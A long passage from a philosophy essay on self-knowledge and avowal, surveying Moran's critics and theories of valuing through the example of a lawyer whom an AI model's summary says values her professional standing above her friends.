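If this is right, the woman's trouble is that her reasons don't affect the attitude, and her way of knowing about it is at most a sign of that trouble. This seems a better answer than Moran's. It also fits the perfect observer, who knows everything about attitudes that her reasons may not affect. Moran could accept this answer and give up only an argument for the further claim that people's agency is what entitles them to say what they believe. Gertler allows that this claim may be true and argues only that the facts about jurors and gamblers don't establish it.

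Gertler counts a revision as critical reflection only if the person bases it on appropriate reasons, such as evidence. Without this restriction, the account would include someone who had trained herself to accept comforting thoughts and reject upsetting ones until it became second nature, because her beliefs would respond directly to her reasons, even though those reasons were terrible. Roy's case is harder because he does base his belief on evidence, but he lets his affection determine how much weight he gives each piece.

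O'Brien is more sympathetic to Moran about agency, but like Moya she thinks he still has to explain how people know what they have concluded. On her reconstruction, a person knows because she understands what deliberation is, and therefore that whatever she concludes will be her belief. But a small child can wonder where his toy is, remember that his aunt keeps putting things in the wrong places, and announce, "I believe that teddy could be anywhere." He seems to know his own mind without understanding much about deliberation. O'Brien would credit him with a practical awareness of deliberating that he can't yet put into concepts. An empiricist could say more simply that his reports reliably match his conclusions. Moran replies that he wanted to explain only why a person who is asked what she believes may answer by thinking about the world. That gives him less to explain, but he still has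 to account for the child, who can also answer that question.

### Minds that other things have formed

The philosopher Jane Heal raises a broader doubt, which Moran quotes in his 2004 replies. She writes that she is passive with respect to many of her beliefs and has no option but to carry on with them. Moran describes people as making up their minds under the guidance of reason, but Heal says that to a considerable extent "we have our minds formed for us" by factors beyond our control. If she is right, people might mostly be imagining that they have the standing to make up their minds.

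Moran replies that he claims only that a person can sometimes reach a conclusion by assessing the reasons for it, and he doubts that Heal means to deny this. He never claimed that people form most of their attitudes by deliberating. If they had to, they would have far too few beliefs to get by.

He then takes the example that seems to favour her most. When he opens his eyes in his kitchen, he can't help believing that the things he sees are there, but he argues that this is because he has no reason to doubt his eyes. If someone had told him that he was in an experiment and that what he saw would be unreal, he might well not form the belief. He concedes that a person sometimes still feels inclined to believe appearances even when she knows better. Ordinarily, though, even a belief based on the senses depends partly on what else a person believes.

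This is a good answer if Heal's complaint is about where beliefs come from. The lawyer may have picked up her regard for standing from her first employer without considering it, but that alone wouldn't prevent her from defending it now, just as people can defend views they absorbed as children.

Moran's argument is that reasoning would be pointless if people's conclusions never became their beliefs. This is a weaker answer if the complaint is about how many of our attitudes we could change by thinking. Moran calls the capacity to have one's reasons determine one's attitudes "partial, fragile, and imperfect", and he says that this suits his purposes, because he wants to understand why its failures matter. But his argument can't establish how often it fails, since reasoning could still have a point if people's conclusions governed their views about pharmacies and telephones but had hardly any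 effect on their feelings about their families.

### Responsibility for an attitude one doesn't endorse

Another commentator, Bernard Reginster, took Moran to mean that a person gives up responsibility for her attitudes merely by viewing them as a spectator would. Moran calls that view implausible and says he does not hold it. He accepts an example of Heal's in which a person asked to take on a burdensome task thinks about her shame at an earlier failure when judging whether people can rely on her this time. She is treating herself as someone with a track record, and it would be irresponsible of her not to.

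The gambler can be evasive in two ways. He could ignore the evidence about himself and tell his family not to worry about his history, since he hereby renounces it. Or he could use that evidence to avoid committing himself, telling them that whether he'll gamble again is an empirical question, that they know the odds as well as he does, and that they should plan accordingly. Moran uses Sartre's term "bad faith" for this kind of tactical switching between the two points of view.

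Moran's most delicate example comes from Kingsley Amis. A married man walks home after a casual infidelity, disliking himself for it. Then he feels rather a good chap for disliking himself, and then he doesn't like himself at all for feeling a good chap. The husband goes wrong because he uses his shame as evidence while deciding whether to go on feeling so ashamed. The shame is to his credit only if he has settled that question, and he has just reopened it. Moran doesn't object to the man's looking at his own shame, since people can fully endorse their anger at an injustice and also be pleased, if unattractively, at what it shows about them.

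Moran also separates two ways of taking responsibility for an attitude. A person takes internal responsibility by holding the attitude open to reasons, so that she would lose it if she came to think it unwarranted. Avowal involves this kind of responsibility. She takes external responsibility by managing the attitude from outside, without treating it as an answer to any question about its object. Moran's example is a man with a phobia of the harmless spider in his bath. He can't get rid of the fear by considering the spider, but he can take responsibility for it by seeking treatment or warning his family not to laugh, even though he thinks the fear is baseless.

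In the book Moran sounds less accommodating. He lists training, mental discipline, drugs and the help of friends as ways people produce attitudes in themselves, and says that such an attitude is "inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it". It's as if someone had done to herself what Nigella did to Nigel. McGeer thinks this is too severe, and calls Moran a "deliberative purist". She finds it odd to class training with drugs. A novice pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her gut, and that under stress she may not. It makes sense for her to arrange for a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot, and nobody would think less of her judgement for it.

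McGeer's main example is Camden Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth, but he has pleaded with her on behalf of his young friend Fred Vincy, whom she will marry only if Fred reforms. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother realizes that if he keeps quiet, he will have a chance with Mary himself. He knows how strongly he is tempted, so he warns Fred and confesses the temptation, because he thinks that telling Fred is the surest way to hold himself to his better intention. McGeer finds this admirable. She also argues that people whose attitudes easily follow their deliberations may be using their reason to deceive themselves.

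Moran needn't deny that Farebrother acts responsibly, especially after what he concedes in 2004. But McGeer seems right that the word "alienated" makes Farebrother's way of dealing with himself sound like a defect, when the defect is the temptation, which he has handled well. Farebrother did rely on avowal, though. He could arrange for Fred to hold him to his loyalty only because he had already decided, by thinking about Fred and Mary, that loyalty was the better course.

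The lawyer could manage herself in the same way. She has already decided what her friends are worth, so she could ask one of them to ring her whenever she cancels a dinner because of a client. If this worked, her calendar would change, but she might still feel drawn to every awards evening.

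## Does she lack endorsement, or the ability to express what she feels?

On Moran's account, the woman in analysis can't speak for her sense of betrayal because she doesn't think her brother betrayed her. The philosopher David Finkelstein argues instead, in *Expression and the Inner* (2003), that a person's state of mind is conscious if she can express it merely by ascribing it to herself, and unconscious if she can't, whether or not she approves of it.

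Finkelstein's example is a man named Max, who has repeatedly left his mother stranded at the airport. Thinking this over, Max infers, correctly and on good evidence, that he is angry with her. But when he says "I'm angry with my mother", he is only reporting a conclusion, much as he might report one about a cousin. His statement doesn't express his anger the way failing to turn up at the airport did.

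Another man might say the same words because he is furious and wants somebody to know. As Fan explains in *Transparent Self-Knowledge of Attitudes and Emotions*, Finkelstein thinks such a statement both asserts something, so it can be true or false, and shows the speaker's state of mind, as a scowl would. This would explain why people normally take a speaker's word about her own feelings. If her words themselves show anger, she is angry, and what she says is true.

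Finkelstein needs the word "merely" because Max could also show his anger while reporting it. Suppose he says, in a clipped tone, "My therapist tells me I'm angry with my mother." Anyone listening can hear the anger in his tone, but he would show just as much of it by reading out her flight number in the same voice. His anger is still unconscious, because he can't express it merely by saying that he has it. If it were conscious, he could express it by writing "I'm angry with you" in a letter, without any tone of voice.

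Jonathan Lear later built on this test in *A Case for Irony* (2011). As Mejia-Rivas (2016) explains in *Ethical Development and the Varieties of Self-Knowledge*, Lear holds that someone's anger is present in her utterance when she says "I'm furious with you!" in a rage, without having to observe herself first, but not when she infers from her behaviour that she is angry and says so. Lear adds that the angry words may replace other ways her anger would have come out, such as shaking, hitting out, becoming depressed or feeling guilty. This makes the test easier to apply, because if Max really began to express his anger by talking about it, one might expect him to start turning up at the airport.

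The woman's forgotten birthdays look much like Max's absences. Moran says the woman reports her sense of betrayal without expressing it. Finkelstein could say the same, but they would disagree about what has to change. Suppose she rings her brother and says, her voice cracking, "I feel so betrayed by you," but still thinks that a frightened seven-year-old did nothing wrong. Finkelstein would say that her feeling has become conscious, while Moran would say that she still can't avow it.

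### Feelings that people reject but still have

In *From Transparency to Expressivism* (2012), which Fan discusses, Finkelstein argues that Moran's transparency condition doesn't carry over from belief to other attitudes. A person can't find out whether she is afraid or fond of something by asking "Is it true?", so Finkelstein tries a more general question, "Ought I, rationally, to have this attitude?" He then describes people who know what they feel even though this question gives them the wrong answer or none. Max, who has a spider phobia, finds a spider on the pillow beside him and shouts for someone to take it away because he is afraid of it. He knows his fear is irrational. Finkelstein is fond of Sadie, a friend's dog he sometimes looks after. He doesn't think reason requires him to be fond of her, but he has no trouble saying he is.

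In Moran's own example, a man with a spider in his bath is in the same position as Max, and Moran counts him as failing to meet a norm. Finkelstein can agree that something is wrong with the fear, but his objection is about how Max knows of it. Max doesn't infer that he is frightened from noticing that he has backed against the wall. So a person can fail the transparency condition without having to study herself as an observer would.

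Fan replies on Moran's behalf that Finkelstein asks the wrong question. Pascal's wager may persuade someone that she ought to believe in God, since the reward would be so great if God exists, and she may still not believe. But nobody can believe something without holding it true, and Moran relies on this link. Fan uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's work to find similar links for other attitudes. On this view, to want something is to judge it desirable, and to love it is to judge it lovable. Finkelstein should therefore ask whether Sadie is lovable, not whether he ought to be fond of her.

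That is a better question, but a person could answer yes and still not be fond of the dog. Moran himself says he can acknowledge that a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva is worth desiring in some way without desiring it. Fan considers a chain-smoker who judges quitting desirable but doesn't want to quit, and answers that the smoker also finds smoking desirable. That may be true of smokers, but someone can have no wish to see Geneva even when there is nothing else she would rather do.

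Fan gives up the strict link for emotions because they also involve bodily responses that people don't directly control. Fan claims only that certain beliefs and judgements typically cause emotions. Someone can find out whether she is proud of her house by asking whether she owns a beautiful house and whether owning one is praiseworthy. Max can ask whether there is a spider in his room and whether that is dangerous. Fan accepts that this method is only "generally reliable", because the beliefs and judgements can occur without the emotion, and the emotion can occur without them.

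The method fails in the case that Finkelstein raised. Max thinks the spider is harmless, so he would wrongly conclude that he isn't afraid of it. The method also seems to turn Moran's view into the one he opposes. If Max can work out that he is afraid from what he thinks about spiders and what such thoughts usually cause, his sister could do the same once he had told her what he thinks. He would be attributing the fear to himself from evidence about its causes.

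Fan also argues that Finkelstein's own theory does no better. Suppose Max catches sight of a spider, his heart races, and he shouts that he is afraid. A moment later he recognises it as his brother's tarantula and realises that he doesn't find it fearful. According to Fan, Max's words expressed his bodily response and not fear, so a person can sincerely say that he is afraid without showing any fear. But most people would say that Max was afraid for a second and then got over it. Fan can't say this, because on the Davidsonian view fear has to come from a belief that the thing is fearful. Phobias are a good reason to doubt that view.

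Moran's 2004 replies suggest a better defence. He says that someone who is ashamed of wanting something trivial and disgusting, and who wants it precisely because it is trivial and disgusting, may still acknowledge the desire as his own. The object appeals to him in some respect, even if wanting it conflicts with his other values. Fear may work similarly. The spider looks horrible to Max, whatever he thinks about its bite, so perhaps he can tell that he is afraid by attending to the spider. But if how a thing strikes someone is enough to meet the transparency condition, he can meet it without endorsing his attitude. This defence would explain how Max knows he is afraid, but Moran would have to give up the connection between transparency and endorsement.

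Lear complains that Moran gives a person only two ways to know her attitude, either by interpreting evidence about herself or by judging that the attitude is warranted. Lear considers one of Moran's two versions of the case, in which someone is angry at her dead father. She might feel her anger vividly and put it into words while knowing that it isn't warranted, since her father could hardly have avoided dying. Lear thinks that states like hers are central to psychoanalytic work.

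Mejia-Rivas accommodates her case by distinguishing three kinds of self-knowledge. A person has *endorsed* self-knowledge of her anger if, in saying that she is angry, she can express both the anger and her endorsement of it. Her self-knowledge is *merely expressive* if she can express the anger by saying this but can't endorse it, and *third-personal* if she can't express the anger by ascribing it to herself. Moran allows for merely expressive self-knowledge in a few passages, but he groups it with the third-personal kind because neither obeys the transparency condition. In a phrase that Mejia-Rivas quotes from the book, Moran says that what such a person knows may as well be about "the voices in her head". This seems wrong about a daughter who is shouting at her father's photograph, because she isn't overhearing someone else. It's fairer as a comment on how little her verdict affects her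 anger.

Lear and Moran also disagree about what treatment is for. Lear doesn't think analysis has to make the anger go away. He wants the patient to find "creative and life-fulfilling ways of living with" the fantasy behind it, instead of being stuck in routines she doesn't understand. Mejia-Rivas thinks this is second best, because a healthy person's attitudes respond to her judgements, but that Lear's kind of self-knowledge can help a patient reach Moran's. Someone who cross-examines her anger whenever it appears may never find out what it is about. And if the anger will never respond to her judgement, fighting it will only make her more anxious.

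The mistake may also lie in her judgement rather than her anger. Mejia-Rivas supposes that the father neglected his daughter for years, and that her anger at his death is the only way she registers the neglect. A therapist who talked her out of the anger on the grounds that dying isn't a wrong would leave her more consistent but worse off. This is a good reason for her to voice the anger before she decides what to think of it. The case also partly supports Moran, because the daughter has good reason to decide eventually and will need to think about her father to do so.

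### A patient who avows too easily

Lear's patient Mr. A has no trouble endorsing what he feels. He lives in what Lear calls a world of betrayal, and sees betrayal everywhere. When he wants to know whether he feels betrayed, he considers what other people have done, as the transparency condition requires. If a friend arrives late for lunch or his analyst takes August off, Mr. A can give reasons for calling it a betrayal, and life is ambiguous enough that he keeps finding such reasons. If he came to avow that someone had betrayed him early in life, he would be adding one more example. Lear says that this avowal would be "part of his defense".

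Moran accepts the example and says that avowal can be "so much shtick" for the right kind of neurotic, and that even a compulsive, angry rant can be a form of it. Someone practised at rationalising is most comfortable among reasons, so bringing his sense of betrayal into the open may only give him more to rationalise. Moran still holds that the capacity for avowal is necessary for the kind of self-consciousness that could make sense of a link with freedom or rationality, but he concedes that acquiring this capacity is not sufficient for "cure, truth, reason or freedom".

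Perhaps Moran didn't need to concede so much. In the same replies, he says that first-person authority exists only to the extent that a person's reasons really determine his attitudes. If Mr. A would have found betrayal whatever his friends did, then their conduct isn't determining his attitude, and Moran could have denied that Mr. A was exercising that authority. But Mr. A goes through the same steps as everybody else and wouldn't notice a difference. People could then never tell by reflection alone whether they had avowed an attitude with authority or had only taken the same steps without it.

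Moran's concession also doesn't answer Finkelstein's objection that avowal isn't necessary for an attitude to be conscious. The daughter who shouts at the photograph can't avow her anger in Moran's sense, but the anger is conscious, and talking about it may do her good. Moran can answer that he means a more demanding kind of self-consciousness. That's reasonable, as long as he doesn't treat an observer's knowledge as the only alternative to it.

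The philosopher Taylor Carman accepts much of Moran's picture, including the claim that avowing an attitude is a real way of knowing it. But he thinks Moran over-intellectualises the first person by treating first-person attitudes as matters of reflection or deliberation. He finds this implausible and thinks Moran's main argument doesn't need it. People have many attitudes in a first-person way before they reflect on them. A man who bursts out laughing at a joke hasn't considered whether it merits amusement, and doesn't need to watch himself laugh to know that he is amused.

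Moran usually answers that he requires only that a person be able to ask whether an attitude is warranted. He compares transparency with the avoidance of contradiction. Everybody has some contradictory beliefs, but someone who discovers a contradiction in her own has to do something about it, even if she only becomes less confident. This is a good answer for belief, but it's less convincing for amusement, because a man who decides that a joke was feeble can go on giggling without having anything to correct. Carman's charge therefore seems fair for at least some attitudes.

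### Two ways of being unable to endorse an attitude from the inside

Saying that a person can't endorse an attitude from the inside may mean that she has no first-person access to it and knows of it only from evidence. It may also mean that she feels the attitude but rejects it, as Max does with his fear of spiders and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict does with his craving. Whether she has first-person access to an attitude is separate from whether she endorses it, and she may not have decided either way.

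| | Endorsed | Rejected | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Felt** | Mr. A feels betrayed and can always give reasons for it. | Max is terrified of a spider that he thinks is harmless. | A man feels jealous when his wife meets an old boyfriend, and can't decide whether he has any cause. |
| **Known only from evidence** | Max infers that he is angry with his mother, and let us suppose he thinks she deserves it. | The analysand denies that her brother betrayed her. The lawyer denies that standing is worth more than friends. | The analysand, in the milder version of her case, can't decide whether her brother betrayed her. |

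In the version of the case that Moran mostly argues from, the analysand neither feels the betrayal nor endorses the belief that she was betrayed, so the case can't show which lack causes her trouble. Finkelstein can attribute her flat report to her lack of access to the feeling, and Moran can attribute it to her not endorsing the belief. It's more useful to change one of these factors and keep the other fixed.

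If she rings her brother and her voice cracks, she no longer has to rely on the analyst or her dreams to know what she feels. But her verdict hasn't changed. She can't defend the accusation, and if her brother asks what he did wrong, she has nothing to tell him.

Now suppose instead that her brother's later leaks persuade her that he did betray her, so that she can avow the belief. She might still say it coolly, and go on learning about her hurt from the birthdays she forgets. This case is a problem for Moran's account, which leads one to expect her attitude to follow from her verdict. Beliefs nearly always do follow in this way, but a person can be quite sure that she has every right to be furious, and have good evidence that she is, without being able to feel it.

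So she lacks both endorsement and the ability to express what she feels, and gaining one wouldn't automatically give her the other. Mr. A has both and is no better off, so being in the top left corner of the table doesn't mean a person is healthy.

The lawyer belongs with the analysand, though less securely. Her verdict is clear, because she answered without wavering, but her access is harder to judge. When a client invites her to an awards evening, she may feel a flutter of excitement and know it without checking her calendar. But that excitement isn't the same as feeling that her standing matters more than a friend's wedding. On Finkelstein's test, she feels that only if she can express the value by telling her friend "I care more about my standing than about you", rather than using those words to summarise two years of cancelled dinners. It isn't obvious what expressing it would sound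 like, because ranking one good above another doesn't have a familiar tone of voice or facial expression the way anger does.

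## Does an account built on belief also hold for values?

Moran built his account around belief, where reaching a verdict and having the attitude are almost the same thing. Someone who looks at the time and concludes that the pharmacy is open thereby believes that it's open. The lawyer has also concluded that her friends are worth more than her standing, but we can't safely predict from this how she'll spend Thursday evening. If a verdict about what matters leaves so much undecided, the account may hold for only part of valuing.

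### Desires that depend on reasons

Desire is the nearest thing to valuing that Moran discusses at length. In *Authority of Self-Consciousness*, the fourth chapter of his book, he separates brute desires from judgment-sensitive ones. Brute desires, such as hunger and fatigue, come over a person whether or not she sees any point in them, and she has to deal with them as she would a broken leg. Wanting to change jobs or learn French is judgment-sensitive, because it depends on what she thinks is good about the new job or about knowing French. If she stopped believing those things, she would lose her justification for the desire, and Moran adds that this should make some difference to whether the desire persists.

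In one of Moran's examples, a man concludes that he really wants to cancel a trip to Isfahan until he can stay for longer than a week. He doesn't expect to keep wanting this if his reasons no longer hold. He might find some trick to keep the desire, but Moran says that if tricks were his only influence over it, this would be "the very expression of his alienation from it".

A desire is judgment-sensitive if a person could arrive at it by practical reasoning, even if they did not. A sensation such as a toothache cannot be reached this way. Moran thinks most of the desires people act on are judgment-sensitive, although philosophers since Plato have concentrated on hunger and lust.

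The lawyer's desire for standing seems to be one of them. She can say that standing is good because it brings interesting cases and because judges listen to her. If she learned that the awards went to whichever firm bought the most tables, she would stop wanting one. So her reasons affect whether she wants standing, but don't seem to affect how much. She might think it deserved only a third of the evenings she gives it. A desire can fit Moran's description of what should happen when it loses its justification and still be far stronger than the person's reasons support.

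Moran's own remarks about the trip to Geneva and about shameful desires together imply that a favourable verdict may not produce a desire, and that an unfavourable one may not remove a desire or make it feel foreign. He still holds that someone who pursued an object without finding anything appealing in it, even unconsciously, wouldn't be desiring it.

The lawyer easily meets this condition. She likes it when people cross a room to talk to her, and she can say so while thinking about the room and the people. She would have readily agreed if the assistant had written only that she wanted professional standing, but she objects to the claim that she *values* it above her friends.

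### Wanting to want something

Moran's account would carry over to values directly if valuing a thing were just believing it valuable, as the philosopher Michael Smith has said it is. The lawyer would then find out whether she valued standing more than her friends by asking whether standing was worth more, and her "no" would leave her in the same position as the woman in analysis. But *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) cites several philosophers who reject this view. One of them, Gary Watson, came to think that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", and that judging something good has no fixed connection with motivation.

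In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), David Lewis had another reason not to equate valuing something with believing it to be a value. He defines a value, roughly, as something people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. If valuing something meant believing it to be a value, this definition would be circular. He therefore defines valuing in terms of desires alone. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, quote his formula that "valuing is just desiring to desire". An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it desires the drug without valuing it.

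The lawyer presumably does not want to want standing more than she wants her friends' company. She would be relieved to find that she cared less about awards evenings. On Lewis's account, then, the assistant's summary is wrong. She desires standing more, but she values her friends more, because their company is what she wants to want.

This seems to dismiss the case too quickly, since people can also learn about their second-order desires from evidence. Suppose her records show that she rereads a famous advocate's memoirs every January to revive her ambition, pays a coach to keep her motivated, and muted her friends' group chat because it made her miss them. Anyone would infer that she wants to want standing, and she might accept the inference and still deny that standing is worth it. Lewis would then have to say that standing is a value she knows only from evidence, so the difficulty his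 account was meant to remove for first-order desires would recur for second-order ones.

It also matters why someone wants to have a desire. The lawyer might want to enjoy her friends more because clients warm to people with a full private life. She would then desire to desire her friends' company, but it would be strange to say she valued her friends. A defender of Lewis could answer by counting as values only the desires a person wants to have for their own sake.

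This answer doesn't meet one of Moran's objections. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a person who acts on a second-order desire as working on herself as she would on somebody else, with arguments, threats and bribes. Moran replies that people can do this, but that they typically come to want something by thinking about the thing itself. The lawyer can wish that she were a more devoted friend without thinking about any of her friends, so the wish isn't an avowal of what they are worth to her.

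Lewis does direct her attention outward at one point, because he takes the ideal conditions for valuing something to include imagining it as fully as possible. The lawyer has pictured next year's awards dinner down to the seating plan. She has probably never pictured her friend's wedding in that much detail, and a list of cancelled dinners won't give her that picture.

### Four parts of valuing

Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing takes more than desires of any order. As Kubala presents his essay *Valuing* (2010), someone who values a thing for its own sake meets four conditions:

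1. She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is prone to a range of emotions about it, depending on what happens.
3. She tends to experience those emotions as merited.
4. She tends to treat certain considerations about it as reasons when she decides what to do.

An opera lover believes that going to the opera is worthwhile, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung*, and is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She isn't embarrassed by these feelings, and she gives opera some priority when she plans her week.

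Only the first condition is a verdict that a person can reach just by thinking about opera. This explains why people judge so many more things valuable than they value. In an example that Kubala takes from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without the emotional investment that would amount to valuing them. A person can judge any number of things valuable, but her time and feelings are limited, so there need not be anything wrong with her if she doesn't value them all.

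Moran argues that deliberation would be pointless if people's conclusions didn't become their beliefs. That argument doesn't extend to valuing. Concluding that the sagas are valuable has a point even for a person who never comes to care about them, since that person might still vote to fund a library that keeps them.

The lawyer meets Scheffler's conditions fairly well if the question is only whether she values standing. She believes it is worth something. When a directory of leading lawyers moved her down a rank, she slept badly for a week, and she thinks one bad night was reasonable, though a week was silly. When she gets an invitation, she counts a senior judge's attendance as a reason to go. So she values her standing and can avow this.

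But the assistant made a comparison, and Scheffler's list doesn't mention comparisons. It has to be stretched to cover them:

- **Belief.** She believes that her friends are worth more, so she plainly fails this condition.
- **Emotion.** The directory cost her a week's sleep, and missing her old friend's wedding cost her one gloomy evening. On this evidence she is more vulnerable where her standing is concerned.
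- **Merit.** She thinks those reactions were the wrong way round. She doesn't experience the difference between them as merited, so she fails here too.
- **Reasons.** This one is hard to judge. If she thought each time that the client would do more for her name than the dinner would do for her friendships, she meets the condition. But she may have thought that she could see her friend any week, while the client was in town for one night. She would then never have weighed standing against friendship at all, and her calendar would look the same (one of the limits of behavioural evidence).

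She meets one of the four conditions, or perhaps two. Kubala reads Scheffler as making all four necessary, and on that reading she doesn't value standing above her friends. But what she has is much more like a value than hunger is, because she has feelings about her standing, remembers slights to it and may well reason from it.

Kubala argues that the first condition isn't necessary. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of spectators' time, but he gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He watches the matches in pubs, learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and isn't ashamed of any of this. At first he doesn't realise he has come to value football. When someone points it out and asks him whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values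 football anyway.

Perhaps Rafael values only the excitement of a big tournament. Kubala suggests watching what he does after the tournament ends. If he keeps following matches, he values football.

Like the lawyer, Rafael has learned of a value from evidence and refuses to call its object worthwhile, but he isn't alienated from it. He thinks his disappointment was the right response to the match, and he would happily explain what was wrong with the defending. The lawyer can't say anything like this about the week she lost over a directory. So alienation from a value seems to depend less on whether a person judges its object worthwhile than on whether she thinks her feelings about it are merited.

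One might reply that nobody can think a defeat merits disappointment without finding something good in football. Kubala answers by imagining that he loves a trashy television show. Its cancellation would seem to him to merit sadness, if only because he is emotionally vulnerable to the show. This answer is weak, because every emotion would be merited if being prone to it were enough. Rafael probably does see something good in football, even if he wouldn't defend it as a worthy pursuit. He can still speak for his feelings by thinking about the match, which is most of what Moran asks for. Jahn and Beck point out that Scheffler isn't very attached to the first condition. He says readers who don't share some of his other views could drop it and keep the remaining three.

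### Is the pattern itself the value?

Eric Schwitzgebel's account is less favorable to the lawyer. In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), he describes Ethan, whose inward and outward actions and reactions fit someone who cares more about an awesome pickup truck than a four-year university. Schwitzgebel thinks that roughly the same facts make it true that Ethan wants the truck more, values it more and believes it is better. If the lawyer's life fits the corresponding pattern, she also *believes* that standing is more important than friends. Her "no" would be outweighed by hundreds of other reactions.

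Jahn and Beck call this kind of theory a surface account of valuing, on which valuing something means having enough of the characteristic tendencies in action, feeling and deliberation. On a layer account, valuing something means having an underlying mental state that represents it as valuable, and this state causes the tendencies. The two accounts differ on the case of Barak, who used to be a devoted partner to Abby. He becomes so depressed that he makes no effort with her and feels little about her troubles, but he still says sincerely that he values their partnership. A layer theorist can accept that he does, while a surface theorist has to say that he no longer values it.

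With her friends, the lawyer is a little like Barak, except that she has plenty of energy for clients. A layer theorist could say that she has two states, one that ranks standing first and drives her choices, and another that ranks friends first and produces her answer. The assistant would then have something hidden to find. On a surface account, nothing lies behind the pattern of how she acts, feels and thinks, so once she knows that pattern, she knows what she values. Inward reactions count, so her "no" and her unease about the wedding are part of the pattern too. The right verdict may be that she sort of values standing more and sort of doesn't.

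Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts, and they think the choice depends partly on what people want to use the concept of valuing for. A layer account may explain behaviour more deeply, while a surface account encourages people to examine themselves, since they can't excuse their conduct by sincerely professing good values. But someone might adopt the surface account because she values self-examination, apply it to herself, and discover that she doesn't value self-examination.

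The surface account is more useful to a friend who wants to know whether to expect the lawyer on Thursday, but it gives too little weight to her answer. Another lawyer with the same calendar and the same bad week might say that a career like hers is worth losing a few friendships and that she would do it again. On a surface account, the two women differ in a handful of reactions, though their friends would think they differed a great deal.

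### Finding out what one values

If valuing includes being prone to certain emotions, a person can't tell whether she values something just by considering its worth. She also needs to know how she reacts, and often she'll have to notice it. Quassim Cassam argues in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that this is normal for human beings. He distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character and values. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, people often get it wrong, and they normally need evidence for it. Cassam thinks that philosophers who rely on rational reflection are describing an imaginary species, *homo philosophicus*, whose members have exactly the attitudes that their reasons support. Because human beings aren't like this, they may learn little about what they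 want by asking what they ought to want.

Krista Lawlor makes a similar case for desire in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009). In her example, Katherine infers that she wants another child, partly because she notices something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. Lawlor thinks people routinely know what they want by finding the best explanation of such inner promptings.

*Attitude and Commitment* (Kloosterboer, 2019) quotes an objection from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. Boyle accepts that Katherine's feelings indicate a desire beginning to form. But he thinks she wants to know whether she can genuinely embrace the decision to have another child, and to him, investigating this as a matter of fact sounds like alienation or even bad faith. Kloosterboer replies that Boyle has changed the question. Katherine might want another child and decide against it for the sake of her career,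 so knowing what she wants isn't the same as knowing what to do.

Kloosterboer has her own objection to Lawlor. Katherine first has to recognise her reaction as envy, and the envy might reveal a deep desire or just a bad mood. If she needed further evidence to interpret it, and more evidence for that evidence, she would never reach a conclusion. At some point she has to treat a reaction as expressing her own view of things. Kloosterboer adds that if she herself felt an urge to scream at the opera, she would immediately disown it rather than take it as a sign of her deeper values.

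This shows that a person can't learn everything about her mind from evidence, but not that she must avow the particular attitude she is looking for. The lawyer avows other attitudes, such as her intention to attend a dinner and her pleasure when a judge remembers her name. The assistant's conclusion can rest on those even if she rejects it. An urge can also be evidence even if the person disowns it. If Kloosterboer felt an urge to scream at every opera she attended for ten years, she might reasonably wonder whether she liked opera.

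Boyle's charge of alienation seems to apply only to someone who infers what she wants and goes no further. Once Katherine suspects that she wants another child, she can think about the weight of a newborn, the noise, and her son having a sister. If this appeals to her, she can say "I want another child" as anybody would, and she is talking about the child rather than the evidence that prompted her to ask.

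Suppose a colleague of the lawyer's uses the same assistant and reads that he values teaching trainees more than winning cases. This astonishes him, because he has always seen himself as an ambitious litigator who put up with trainees. Then he thinks about a trainee who froze at her first hearing and last spring ran a difficult trial by herself. He finds he is prouder of her progress than of anything he has won, and thinks he is right to be. He discovered the value from evidence, just as the lawyer did, but now he can avow it.

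Suppose the company that makes the assistant tells them both that it mixed up their records with other people's. The colleague would shrug, because his view of teaching no longer rests on the summary. The lawyer would be relieved, and would have no reason left to think that she valued standing above her friends. Her self-knowledge is alienated because two years' worth of evidence is still all she has, not because she started from evidence.

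Kloosterboer regards avowals as provisional, since a person has to keep up the commitment she expresses in one. Someone who resolves to write a grant proposal has to stay resolved until it is written. If she stops halfway, this doesn't prove that she never knew her own mind, because she may have changed it for good reasons. Kloosterboer also warns that a person who concentrates on keeping a resolution can overlook signs that it no longer makes sense. The lawyer should bear this in mind before she treats every sign of ambition as a fault to correct, because she might look more closely at her work and decide that some of it is worth the evenings she spends on it.

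### What the evidence leaves open

Akeel Bilgrami would question whether the assistant discovered a value at all. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), he argues that words such as "belief" and "desire" can refer either to dispositions or to commitments. A disposition is a tendency to behave in certain ways, and nobody can fail to live up to a tendency. A commitment is something a person holds herself to. She can have one even while she fails to live up to it, as long as she is ready to accept criticism for the failure and to try to do better. Bilgrami thinks people have special authority only about their commitments, since they couldn't accept criticism for falling short of a commitment they didn't know they had.

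On this view, the eleven cancelled dinners show a disposition but don't establish what the lawyer is committed to. She could be committed to her friends and keep failing them, or committed to her career and acting accordingly. The assistant was entitled to say that she tends to put standing first, but if it meant that she was committed to doing so, it went beyond its evidence.

Bilgrami's distinction helps explain why "I value my standing more than my friends, but it isn't worth more than they are" sounds less absurd than Moore's sentence about the rain. "Value" easily refers to a disposition, and people often have reason to mention dispositions they regret, but rarely a disposition to act as if it were raining.

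Bilgrami's distinction between dispositions and commitments resembles Rey's between central and avowed attitudes, but Bilgrami can better answer Moran's objection that two different kinds of state couldn't conflict. A commitment is a standard for a person's dispositions, so a disposition can violate it.

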